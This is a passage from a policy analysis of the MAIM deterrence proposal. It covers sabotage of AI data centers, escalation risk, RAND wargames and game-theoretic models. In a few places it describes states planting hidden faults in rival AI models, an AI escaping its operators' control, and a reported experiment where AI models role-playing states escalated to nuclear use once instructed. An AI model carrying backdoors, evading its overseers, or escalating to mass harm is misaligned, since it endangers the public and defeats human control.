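AI helps attackers mainly by letting one team work on many targets at once, which a state would need to do to disrupt a whole industry. It mainly gives defenders time, because a company can use models it has not yet released to search its own code, which outsiders may never see. In a MAIM crisis, the defender would also, by assumption, have the best models in the world. But operators are slow to update the equipment that runs a data center's power and cooling because they cannot easily shut it down. AI will probably make brief disruptions more common, but it does much less to lengthen repairs.

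Physical attacks do more lasting damage but are much harder to carry out. Epoch's database lists 15 data center sites in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia, all far from any Chinese base. Delaney notes that China apparently has no long-range missile that Americans could recognize in flight as non-nuclear, which might make Beijing especially reluctant to fire one at a data center.

The United States has more ways to strike from a distance, but not enough for hundreds of targets. In June 2025 it sent seven of its 19 B-2 stealth bombers against two Iranian nuclear sites and fired cruise missiles at a third. Israel had already spent more than a week destroying Iran's air defenses. China's defenses are far stronger, and an American campaign against its AI industry would have many more targets.

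Distance does not fully protect a site, though. Also in June 2025, Ukrainian agents launched small drones from inside Russia and hit bombers at air bases as far away as Siberia. Ukraine's government said the operation took about a year and a half to prepare. The attack damaged aircraft at four bases, which suggests that a determined state could reach a handful of distant sites without missiles, but not that it could reach a hundred.

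The only attack that Delaney says would cause years of delay is a nuclear one. He writes that a few warheads detonated high above the United States would release a pulse of energy that would severely damage the power grid and electronic circuits, including those in data centers. This capability is real, but it doesn't contradict RAND's claim, which is about what states can do without nuclear weapons.

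The owner of a destroyed data center would have to pay for a new one and find the chips. Epoch estimates the cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, including $26 billion for servers and networks, so replacing Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion. The largest companies could raise that much, but they could not buy chips that a rival had kept from reaching them. The long interruption of chip supplies that Hendrycks and Khoja consider possible may therefore be the proponents' best argument that damage would last. Hendrycks and colleagues add that building underground would take three to five times longer, so a victim could not quickly move its replacements out of reach.

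Sabotage might also make a state distrust its own AI. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden faults in American models, or simply claim that it had. American engineers could search for the faults but never prove there were none, and generals might refuse to let the models near weapons. The tactic requires few resources, but it would do more to stop the military use of superintelligence than its development. A company that used a suspect model for AI research could test each result and keep going, and a government that thought it was about to win might accept the risk.

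### The data centers that Iran hit

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed near a site in Bahrain. Reuters' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* describes this as the first time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data center. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. By these accounts, there was no such attack on the biggest providers in 2025, although smaller operators in war zones such as Ukraine may have been attacked.

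Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because it did work for the American military. AWS declined to comment on that claim. Although Iran was not trying to slow AI development, the attack is the best available evidence of how a cloud company copes with being attacked in this way.

AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centers within 100 kilometers of one another, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The Iranian strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, and banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing company reported disruptions. In AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), Mike Chapple, an information technology professor at Notre Dame, says that losing one data center matters little, but losing several in a zone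 may leave too little capacity for the work. AP also notes that the guards, fences and cameras that keep out intruders do not protect against missiles.

*The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the sites were still offline six months later. AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region remained effectively offline. But Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, also quotes the company as saying that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies.

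Both sides of the MAIM debate can cite these strikes. A few drones disabled large facilities for at least half a year, which supports the proponents' view that data centers are fragile. But the customers' work survived because it needed only a small part of Amazon's worldwide capacity. A frontier training run could not move so easily, since few places have room for a project that fills a gigawatt site. Justin Copie, the head of an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce computing capacity is. Backups would preserve an AI developer's models but would not replace the chips needed to improve them. Iran was also attacking its neighbors across the Gulf, while the United States and China would have to strike each other from much farther away.

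### How much time an attack would buy

Some invented numbers show what such a loss would mean for an AI project. Suppose a company has 12 months of work left before it reaches a dangerous capability, and its speed depends only on computing power. An attack then destroys 40 percent of its computing power. If the company never replaces it, the remaining 60 percent needs

12 / 0.6 = 20 months,

which is a delay of eight months. Now suppose the company restores everything after six months. It does 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 months' worth of work during the repairs, leaving 8.4 months at full speed. The total is 14.4 months, a delay of only 2.4.

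If an attack removes a fraction f of the computing power and the owner restores it after R months, before the work is finished, the attack delays the work by f × R months.

Delaney counts sabotage as effective only if it delays American AI development by at least six months. The permanent loss meets this threshold, but the loss that the company repairs in six months falls far short of it. The company would have to go without 40 percent of its computing power for 15 months to fall six months behind. If the attack destroyed 70 percent, about eight and a half months would be enough.

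| Illustrative attack on 12 months of work | Months to finish | Delay | Meets Delaney's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% lost and never restored | 20 | 8 | Yes |
| 40% lost and restored after 6 months | 14.4 | 2.4 | No |
| 40% lost and restored after 15 months | 18 | 6 | Just |
| 40% lost, but the project needs only 60% | 12 | 0 | No |

In the last row, the company stops using the other 40 percent to serve customers. It loses revenue, but the only research time it loses is the time it takes to move the work, which is why the reserve matters. The first row assumes the company was already using everything it had for the dangerous project, which no large AI company does today.

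The delay could be longer than these figures. Repairs can take more than six months, as the Gulf sites show, although AWS was working in a war zone and had other places to put its customers. An attack could also destroy the one site where a run was under way, and moving the run might cause a longer delay than the lost computing power alone would. The delay could also be shorter, because the company would keep its staff, code and saved models, and parts of AI research need little computing power. It would also gain capacity from sites already under construction. A company that had been doubling its capacity every year would be back at its old level in about nine months even if it rebuilt nothing.

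An attacker could strike again after repairs. A campaign that disabled 40 percent of the company's capacity for 15 months would meet Delaney's test, but each round would face better defenses than the last. The campaign would also be a much larger commitment than the single act of sabotage that begins the escalation ladder.

### Whether the leader could finish first

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to leave rivals enough time to stop the leader before it gains what Mazarr calls its "veto power" over their attacks. Stopping the leader becomes harder with time, because an attack on computing power delays the project less the later it comes. If only three months of work remain, losing 40 percent of computing power turns them into five, a delay of two months. To cause a six-month delay, the same attack must come while at least nine months of work remain. A government that waits for firm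 evidence therefore gains less time from its attack, even if the rival has not yet built any defenses.

Once a model is finished, its owner can copy the weights to other sites, so destroying the data center that produced them no longer removes the model. An attacker could still limit how many copies the owner runs, because running millions of AI workers also takes large data centers. That would slow the owner's use of the model, but it would be too late to prevent superintelligence.

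A country with superintelligence would probably gain the ability to block sabotage in stages. A superintelligence could rewrite a company's software in days or weeks, so it might soon shut out foreign hackers. Stopping missiles would take longer because factories have to build interceptors and radars. Pimpale estimates that turning an AI lead into a disarming capability would take two to five years. That is a related problem, but the estimate suggests that physical defenses would lag well behind digital ones. In the meantime, the rival could still attack with missiles but not by hacking, so it could no longer begin with the milder steps on the proponents' escalation ladder.

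Mazarr's objection is also hard to reconcile with his own forecast of gradual, uneven progress, in which no state would suddenly gain the power to block every attack. He can fairly reply that he is adopting the proponents' assumption of a sudden leap to show that it undermines their strategy. But someone who shares his view of gradual progress should put less weight on this objection than on his doubts that attacks could reach enough targets.

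### What sabotage did to nuclear programs

No state is known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier AI program, so the closest evidence about how long sabotage could delay one comes from nuclear programs. Hendrycks and colleagues take Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's centrifuges, as a model for covert sabotage. In each of the main nuclear cases, experts and officials have disagreed about how much time the attackers gained.

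| Attack | What it damaged | Estimates of longer delay | Estimates of shorter delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | The Osirak reactor, before it began operating | Iraq lost its plutonium route and had to use a slower one | Iraq had no active weapons program to delay, and then began one |
| Stuxnet on Iran, about 2009–2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz | 18 months to two years | Little or no delay |
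| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment plants and related sites | One to two years, or longer | A few months |

The Osirak bombing destroyed its target completely. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who used Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons program, but that the program had to take a more difficult technical route. A decade after the bombing, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program. Defenders of the bombing can argue that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb before it invaded Kuwait, though nobody can now test that claim.

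Stuxnet caused Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to break down while their operators saw normal readings. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated the delay to Iran's nuclear program at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, found the evidence for a serious setback weak and pointed out that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the period. The damaged machines were about a tenth of those installed, and Iran had spares. An AI developer with computing power in reserve would likewise be able to replace some of what sabotage destroyed.

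Estimates of how long the June 2025 strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program diverged within days. A preliminary report by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild its main facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. These figures partly measure different things, since a country can restart a few centrifuges long before it restores a whole program. The United States and Israel were at war with Iran again eight months later.

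Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes would both pass Delaney's six-month test on optimistic estimates, but neither clearly would on pessimistic ones. A six-month delay also matters more in AI than in a nuclear program that has taken decades, particularly if the rival is only a few months behind. But Iran was a much weaker opponent with a few known enrichment plants, and the attackers had years to prepare. China would face an industry with many more sites and far more money to replace its losses.

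In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. That stockpile took years to produce and was small enough to move by truck. An AI developer's equivalent is its trained models and the methods for making them, which it could copy to another country in hours.

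## Would an attack stay limited?

A six-month delay would not be worth it if the attack that caused it also started a war. The escalation ladder depends on each side being able to make a limited attack, see how the other responds, and stop. MAIM's critics at RAND doubt that two frightened governments would be so patient, especially if each knew the other was also preparing to attack.

### How fear of an attack becomes a reason to attack

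Thomas Schelling described this danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a chapter on the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both men would rather the burglar left. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other thinks the same.

Under MAIM, Washington and Beijing would watch each other's laboratories and prepare to sabotage them. Each would also know that the other might mistake a harmless project for a bid for dominance. Beijing might therefore attack an American project it did not fear if it thought Washington was about to attack a Chinese one.

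Suppose a government considers three outcomes equally bad: a disaster caused by the rival's AI, a war set off by the government's own attack, and an attack by the rival. It can then compare its choices by adding up the probabilities of these outcomes for each one. The table gives illustrative probabilities in percent.

| Choice | Disaster from the rival's AI | War after striking | Rival strikes first | Total |
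|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, with no fear of attack | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Strike | 10 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| Wait, fearing an attack | 20 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

If the government does not fear an attack, it should wait, because the risk of disaster is 20 percent if it waits and 25 percent if it strikes. If it sees a 10 percent chance that the rival will strike first, it should strike, because the risk of waiting rises to 30 percent, even though neither country's AI has changed. The two risks are equal when the government sees a 5 percent chance of attack. Adding the probabilities slightly overstates the totals, since two disasters could happen together. If the risks are independent, the exact figures for the frightened government are 28 percent for waiting and 23.5 percent for striking, so striking is still less risky.

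The rival can make the same calculation. Once it concludes that the other government's fear has passed 5 percent, it should expect an attack, and its own fear rises far above 5 percent even if it felt safe before. Both governments could end up preferring to strike, although both would have been better off if neither did.

The result depends on how bad it is to be struck first. A country that has lost several data centers is much better off than one that has lost a war. If the government thought being struck first was only a fifth as bad as the other outcomes, it would wait to strike until it put the chance of being struck above 25 percent.

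Striking is better than waiting only if it also removes the danger. A surprise attack on exposed bombers might have done that, but bombing a data center leaves the rival's missiles and hackers in place. If the 10 percent danger remained after a strike, the total for striking would be 35, and waiting would again be better.

The advantage of going first may be larger in cyberspace. Hackers with access to a rival's network can lose it whenever the owner repairs the software, and an advanced AI could find and repair many flaws at once. A government that expected to be locked out would have to use its access soon or lose it, which puts it in a position much closer to that of a general whose bombers are exposed to attack.

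In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller and Frelinger compare the AI race with the change from the 1950s, when the superpowers feared surprise attack, to the late 1960s, when each could be reasonably confident that the other could not disarm it. Frelinger, who began his career at RAND as a nuclear analyst, says survivable weapons made the system more forgiving of errors because a leader no longer had to decide at once. He also says the fears in the AI race are partly self-induced, since they concern what people expect AI to do in the future. A company's excited announcement could therefore raise the fear of attack without changing what either side can do.

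Mueller is less worried than this comparison might suggest. In his chapter for Perry World House, he holds that wars do not start by accident and considers the historical evidence for this strong. Wars between states have been rare, especially over the past 80 years, and he attributes most of the major ones largely to clever leaders who had reasonably good information and decided badly. He sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. But MAIM's proponents expect leaders to believe this. Reciprocal fear can also lead to war without an accident, because in the calculation above each government attacks deliberately.

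### Attacks that are hard to trace

Mueller argues that nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because the United States has sensors that could trace an attack to its source and very few states could carry one out. Lesser attacks, such as hacking, sabotage or the assassination of a researcher, are much easier to hide, and a state that expects to remain hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. But Mueller adds that an attack small enough to hide may also be too small to achieve much.

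Poor attribution also encourages governments to make harsher threats. Suppose a covert attack is worth 20 to the state that carries it out. If the victim is certain to identify the attacker, threatening a punishment of just over 20 is enough to deter the attack. If the victim has only a one in four chance of identifying the attacker, the punishment has to be above 80. Such severe retaliation would do the most harm if the victim blamed the wrong country.

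Attackers sometimes try to get someone else blamed. In February 2018, malware disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Its code contained clues that pointed to North Korean hackers, but researchers found that someone had planted them, and the American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. Investigators had time to correct the mistake because nobody was waiting to retaliate.

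Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war between two powers that a third provokes. Under MAIM, a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might have a reason to provoke one. If Russia sabotaged an American laboratory and Washington blamed Beijing, the dispute might slow both leading AI programs.

Nuclear powers have already fought after a dispute about who was responsible for an attack. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it called militant camps on Pakistani territory. Within four days the two countries were attacking each other's air bases, including one close to the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons, before agreeing to a ceasefire. This is good evidence that two nuclear-armed states can strike each other's territory and stop, but also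 that their targets can change quickly. Neither government believed that its rival was about to gain permanent dominance, so they had less reason to keep fighting than the states in a MAIM crisis would.

Secrecy can help keep a conflict small. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. American officials knew this but kept quiet, partly because they feared that the public would demand a wider war. If China covertly ruined a training run, Washington could treat it as a technical failure. Such secrecy would suit the lower rungs of the proponents' escalation ladder. However, a private company with investors and thousands of employees might find it harder to keep the secret than the US Air Force did.

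### Data centers that do other work

An attacker may intend to harm only an AI project, but the victim will judge the attack by everything it damages. Mueller's list of possible targets includes chip factories, power plants, transmission lines and factories that make products containing AI, as well as researchers and investors. Most of these facilities serve people who have nothing to do with superintelligence. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, banks and a ride-hailing company lost service.

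AI is also becoming part of ordinary military equipment. Vaynman and Volpe, in the same Perry World House volume, compare it to the internal combustion engine, which transformed existing forces but was not itself a weapon. A government that destroyed a rival's computing power would weaken the rival's armed forces, whether or not it meant to.

Some of the companies that own large AI data centers also supply the military. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own three of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database. Those sites may do no military work, but American commanders would have to find that out during an attack, and Chinese planners might not know either.

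James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls a related problem "entanglement". Some satellites and radars serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an enemy that attacks them to win a conventional battle may seem to be preparing a nuclear strike. AI data centers are not part of nuclear command in the same way, so the danger is smaller for now, but it would grow if armed forces came to depend on them for early warning or to plan their response to an attack.

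Taiwan makes it even harder to tell what an attacker intends, because its factories produce most of the world's advanced AI chips. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to coerce it or weaken its armed forces. If American data centers failed during tension in the Taiwan Strait, Washington would have to decide whether Beijing wanted to slow American AI research or was about to invade Taiwan. An invasion would be far more urgent, so military planners would have strong reasons to prepare for it even if they thought it less likely.

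The victim would also have reason to retaliate beyond the AI industry. Mueller thinks that a state losing the AI race might gladly accept damage to its own AI sector in exchange for damage to the leader's, as a chess player gives up a rook to take a queen. To deter that state, the leader would have to threaten something the state valued more than its AI sector. A nuclear threat might discourage a large attack, but Mueller is certain that attacks below some threshold would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. Nobody, including the government that would have to decide, can say in advance exactly where that threshold is.

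### What happened when people played it out

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, the game closest to the MAIM question. It simulates a race to AGI in which the United States or China might use cyberattacks, military force or other extreme measures to protect its lead or hold the other back. The designers want to learn when competitors would resort to such measures, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the contest more or less stable. RAND presents the lessons from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so they do not yet establish whether an AI race is likely to lead to war.

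*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, from Faster, Please!, describes another set of exercises. RAND ran six sessions in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior officials. Participants played members of the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president in emergencies. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI that automates software engineering, including the repair of security flaws, just as the United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications companies, and Taiwan suffers disruptions shortly before a typhoon.

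Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before it disappeared, and others suggested stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it". They favored these actions even though they had no reliable intelligence on the system or on the progress of comparable American models, and did not know who was behind the attacks. The evidence pointed toward Beijing, but an AI beyond its operators' control or a third party could also have been responsible.

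These sessions support the critics' account of the mechanism, particularly the part about losing access. China had begun by closing holes in its own networks, a defensive act, and many players treated it as a reason to attack. But every player took the role of an American official, so the sessions could not show whether Chinese leaders would anticipate this reaction, fear it and strike first.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in a related set of RAND exercises, players who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. This fits Mueller's view that expectations matter more than the technology, and it suggests that the most frightened officials would also want the fewest people to check their reasoning.

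RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games, China exploits American anger about job losses and AI safety before moving on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to respond. A government in that position may blame a foreign state for something its own citizens did, or arrest protesters while foreign agents keep operating. Local officials might also have to deal with the first attacks without clear communication from Washington.

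Players have also turned to military force in *Intelligence Rising*, a game from outside RAND in which teams play governments and other participants in the AI race. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI, and the designers have grown more concerned about this over time. In the game, disrupting the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it and made relations between the rivals less stable.

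All of these results depend heavily on how the designers set up the game. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* gives an unusually clear example, in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The models avoided war, even when one side received additional tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instructed that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear use. They ran each version only a few times and could not say which features of their design explained the difference from earlier studies. The experiment provides little evidence about how presidents behave because the players were not human, but human players also respond to their instructions. A game that instructs players to assume AGI will bring permanent dominance therefore assumes an answer to much of what Fearon and the proponents dispute.

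The small number of games is another problem. If none of seven independent games ended in nuclear war, the true risk in each game could still be as high as 35 percent, because seven games in a row would avoid a risk of that size about one time in twenty. Exercises like these are good for showing planners a problem they had overlooked, such as a response that nobody has the authority to order, but they are a poor way to estimate the probability of a war.

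### Sabotage in RAND's formal models

Formal models avoid some of these difficulties because anyone can check the reasoning. RAND has published several models of the AGI race, but not all of them include attacks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lets countries choose only between a normal and an accelerated pace of development, so it doesn't show whether sabotage would escalate.

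Root (2026) models sabotage in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He begins with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China, in which each player does better by choosing the hostile option whatever the other does. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. The American payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

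| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Sabotaging gives the United States a payoff of 4 rather than 3 if China holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if China sabotages. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Root also finds that mutual sabotage is the outcome, even though mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth.

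A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma always ends this way, so Root's starting result depends on the assumption that a government gains from sabotage even when its rival is holding back. In the earlier calculation about reciprocal fear, a government prefers to wait when it feels safe and attacks only out of fear. This difference matters for policy because reassurance can prevent an attack by a government that is afraid, but would only encourage one that gains from attacking anyway. If China would rather copy American research than destroy it, as Mueller thinks possible, the calculation about fear describes Beijing better than Root's first model does.

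Root then adds repeated rounds, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, and finds that each makes the contest less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because, in game theory, repetition usually makes cooperation easier by letting players punish a betrayal in a later round. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* provides one possible explanation. It models states that can comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret, but cannot attack. As the states come to believe that AGI is near, less time remains to punish a cheater.

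The payoffs in the table show how this could happen. Suppose each round lasts a year and both countries have been holding back. A country that turns to sabotage gains 1 that year, getting 4 instead of 3. If the other country then sabotages it every year, it loses 1 in each of those years, getting 2 instead of 3. Holding back is therefore better only if the contest would last at least one more year on average, so sabotage is the better choice if the chance that AGI will end the contest is above 50 percent each year.

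In the last version of his model, Root adds risks that both countries share, such as losing control of an AI or letting dangerous capabilities spread, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. This gives the proponents some support, because they also count loss of control among the reasons for restraint. But it supports cooperating to stop the spread of dangerous AI, not using sabotage to bring about that cooperation. Like any such model, Root's shows what follows from the payoffs but cannot show that leaders actually have them.

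### The proponents' answer

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of the escalation argument, writing that "escalation is unavoidable" if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. As they do with the earlier objections, they blame superintelligence itself for the escalation and present MAIM as a way to make the conflict more orderly.

This answers the critics well on the 20 percent risk from the rival's AI in the illustrative calculation, which exists with or without MAIM. But the 10 percent fear of being struck first comes from the rival's willingness to attack, which governments would cultivate and announce under MAIM. The proponents can reply that some of this fear would exist anyway, because intelligence agencies and military hackers already routinely prepare attacks on foreign networks. How much of the 10 percent MAIM would add depends on whether announcing the threat makes an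 attack seem more likely or only easier to predict.

The proponents' remedies affect different parts of the calculation. The next table starts with the frightened government from before and again uses invented figures.

| Change | Risk from waiting | Risk from striking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 25 | Strike |
| Talks cut the fear of being struck first from 10 to 2 | 22 | 25 | Wait |
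| Remote sites and an agreed ladder cut the risk of war from 15 to 5 | 30 | 15 | Strike |
| Both changes | 22 | 15 | Strike |

Talks persuade the government to wait. Remote sites make striking more attractive, as in the earlier MAIM game, and so does an agreed escalation ladder. Proponents could accept this, since the risk from the better choice falls from 25 to 15, and a threat that is safe to carry out is easier to believe. But the conditions in the last row are hard to achieve, because if both countries know that a strike carries little risk of war, each has more reason to expect one, and the fear of being struck first is unlikely to stay at 2.

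Mueller points out that governments sometimes place valuable assets near civilians to make their threats of retaliation more believable, because an attack on those assets is then more likely to lead to escalation. Moving data centers away from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would give up that protection. A leading state might agree to move them if it trusted its rivals to attack only in an emergency, but probably not if it expected frequent sabotage.

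An agreed ladder would also be awkward to negotiate. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships at sea, and the rules worked partly because both navies wanted to avoid collisions. A MAIM ladder would go much further, since a government would have to accept that a foreign state might damage its companies without starting a war. Officials could agree to this in private talks, but the companies and the public would not be party to the agreement and might demand retaliation after the first attack.

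Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. The forms that governments could adopt soonest would therefore do the least to calm each side's fear of the other. Inspections might also help least when fear was greatest, because in the RAND model of mutual restraint, verification becomes less effective as AGI seems imminent. At that point in the model, only penalties that would apply after AGI arrives may still deter cheating. The threat of sabotage cannot be such a penalty if, as MAIM's proponents expect, the winner of the race to AGI could block any attack.

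## What the critics would do instead

MAIM's critics accept that a frightened government might attack a rival's AI projects. The proponents want to use that danger to restrain the race, while the critics want to make such an attack less likely. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, Mueller describes three approaches to preventing an attack, which correspond to denial, punishment and positive inducements in deterrence theory. He writes mainly about how the United States and China could deter attacks by each other, but expects most of his analysis to apply to other potential attackers.

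### Mueller's three approaches

Mueller calls the defensive approach "protect and preempt". A government can shoot down incoming missiles, hide important facilities, harden targets, and keep spare capacity at home or in allied countries. Hardening a data center against missiles, software against hackers, and researchers against assassination or bribery requires different measures. Unlike threats and promises, these defenses are already in place when an adversary decides whether to attack, so they don't depend on what it believes Washington would do later.

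But someone has to pay for these defenses in advance. A company that duplicates its equipment and slows its staff with security checks falls behind in the race, so the more it values finishing first, the less willing it will be to do either. An adversary can also attack whatever remains unprotected. Mueller adds that denial deters only if attacking costs something. Suppose success is worth 1,000 to an attacker and good defenses have cut the chance of success to 1 percent. The attempt is then worth 10 on average, which is too little to justify a bombing raid that costs 100 but enough to justify a hack that costs 1. Strong defenses may therefore deter bombing but not hacking.

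The same approach could include attacking the adversary's weapons before it can use them. Mueller warns that this could start a major war. Elsewhere in the chapter, he advises governments against covert preventive attacks on a serious adversary unless they are ready for exposure and escalation.

The second approach is to threaten retaliation. The United States already pays for armed forces meant to fight China, so threats look cheaper than protecting a whole industry. But they are hard to make credible, especially against attacks that are small or hard to trace. A precise red line helps, but it also lets the opponent see how far it can safely go. Leaders also dislike binding themselves, and Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. He mentions an extreme solution, the strategist Herman Kahn's imaginary doomsday machine,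 which would retaliate automatically. That would be a terrible idea for cyberattacks, because the machine might punish the wrong country.

The third approach is to reassure the rival, so that it would rather leave American AI alone than attack it. The options include joint projects between American and Chinese companies, more transparency, and leaving data centers exposed, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Mueller suggests that even an international project without China might reassure Chinese leaders if they expected America's allies to restrain the United States.

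He is cautious about how much reassurance could achieve. Reputations change slowly, and foreign officials can nearly always find an action that confirms their suspicions. Racing hard makes reassurance more difficult, but slowing down might not improve a rival's opinion much. Leaving data centers exposed would reassure a rival only if the rival believed it could do enough damage to make Washington behave, but the American AI industry is large, privately owned and full of duplicate facilities. Rewards also have a credibility problem, since either side can withdraw them. They work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well. A monthly supply of chips, unlike a single shipment, leaves the seller something to withhold.

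Each approach can undermine the others. A government cannot fully protect its data centers and also leave them exposed as a sign of good faith. Sharing technology may ease a rival's fear but improve its ability to attack, and the forces that make retaliation credible can look like preparations for a first strike. Mueller therefore favors measures that cause few of these conflicts, such as better tools for identifying attackers and more spare capacity. He would have teams play the attacker to find weaknesses in the AI industry, because the worst ones may not be obvious. He also wants the US government to stop exaggerating what AGI would do for its military power.

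### The AGI Rideout strategy

Nuclear planners say that a country "rides out" an attack when it absorbs the attack before responding. Frelinger and Mueller apply a similar idea to the whole transition to AGI. They think the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disaster along the way, whatever course the technology takes, and keep its later options open. Under their approach, the country would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

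The strategy does not aim to win the AI race, as proposals for an American sprint to AGI do, or to limit its pace, as MAIM does by seeking years of restraint. A rival could therefore keep improving its AI without facing an attack, as long as it did not use the results for aggression.

An unsigned blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), gives a more detailed but second-hand account. According to the review, the plan includes a national intelligence center to watch for dangerous military uses of AI and a response agency to develop countermeasures quickly. Both would work with the Strategic Capabilities Office, a Pentagon unit that looks for new uses for existing weapons. The reviewer also reports that Frelinger and Mueller reject MAIM's preventive attacks because large strikes on AI infrastructure could set off catastrophic escalation. That is consistent with Mueller's advice in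 his own chapter.

By the same account, they argue against an all-out sprint because it depends on five assumptions: that the United States reaches AGI first, that it gains the advantages quickly, that rivals do not attack in the meantime, that the lead lasts, and that society copes with the disruption. If each assumption were 80 percent likely and independent of the rest, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

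The reviewer sees a contradiction in relying on an intelligence center while doubting that spies could tell when a rival is near AGI, but the two tasks are different. A new missile defense needs factories and flight tests, which satellites and radar can observe, whereas a laboratory can automate its research without any outward sign. The distinction is less helpful for cyberweapons, which a rival can build and test in private. A false alarm from the center would also do less harm, because the United States would waste money on a countermeasure, while a government enforcing MAIM might sabotage a harmless project.

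A harder objection to answer is that the countermeasures might come too late. The reviewer argues that if AI began improving itself at machine speed, enduring the transition might only postpone defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly expect a state with superintelligence to field new weapons faster than its rivals could respond. Frelinger and Mueller's approach works best if new weapons arrive slowly enough for a government agency to keep up, so anyone who expects a sudden leap will find it inadequate. The reviewer also doubts that their plan is fairly cheap, as they describe it, because moving and duplicating data centers takes money and engineers' time that companies would rather spend on AI.

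### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr named his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. Because he expected superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, he worried more about a long series of separate dangers than about a sudden bid for dominance. Terrorists might use AI to create a lethal pathogen, hackers might attack power grids, and AI systems might cause harm that nobody intended. In early 2026 he thought the first of these could come within months, and bombing a rival's data centers would prevent few of them.

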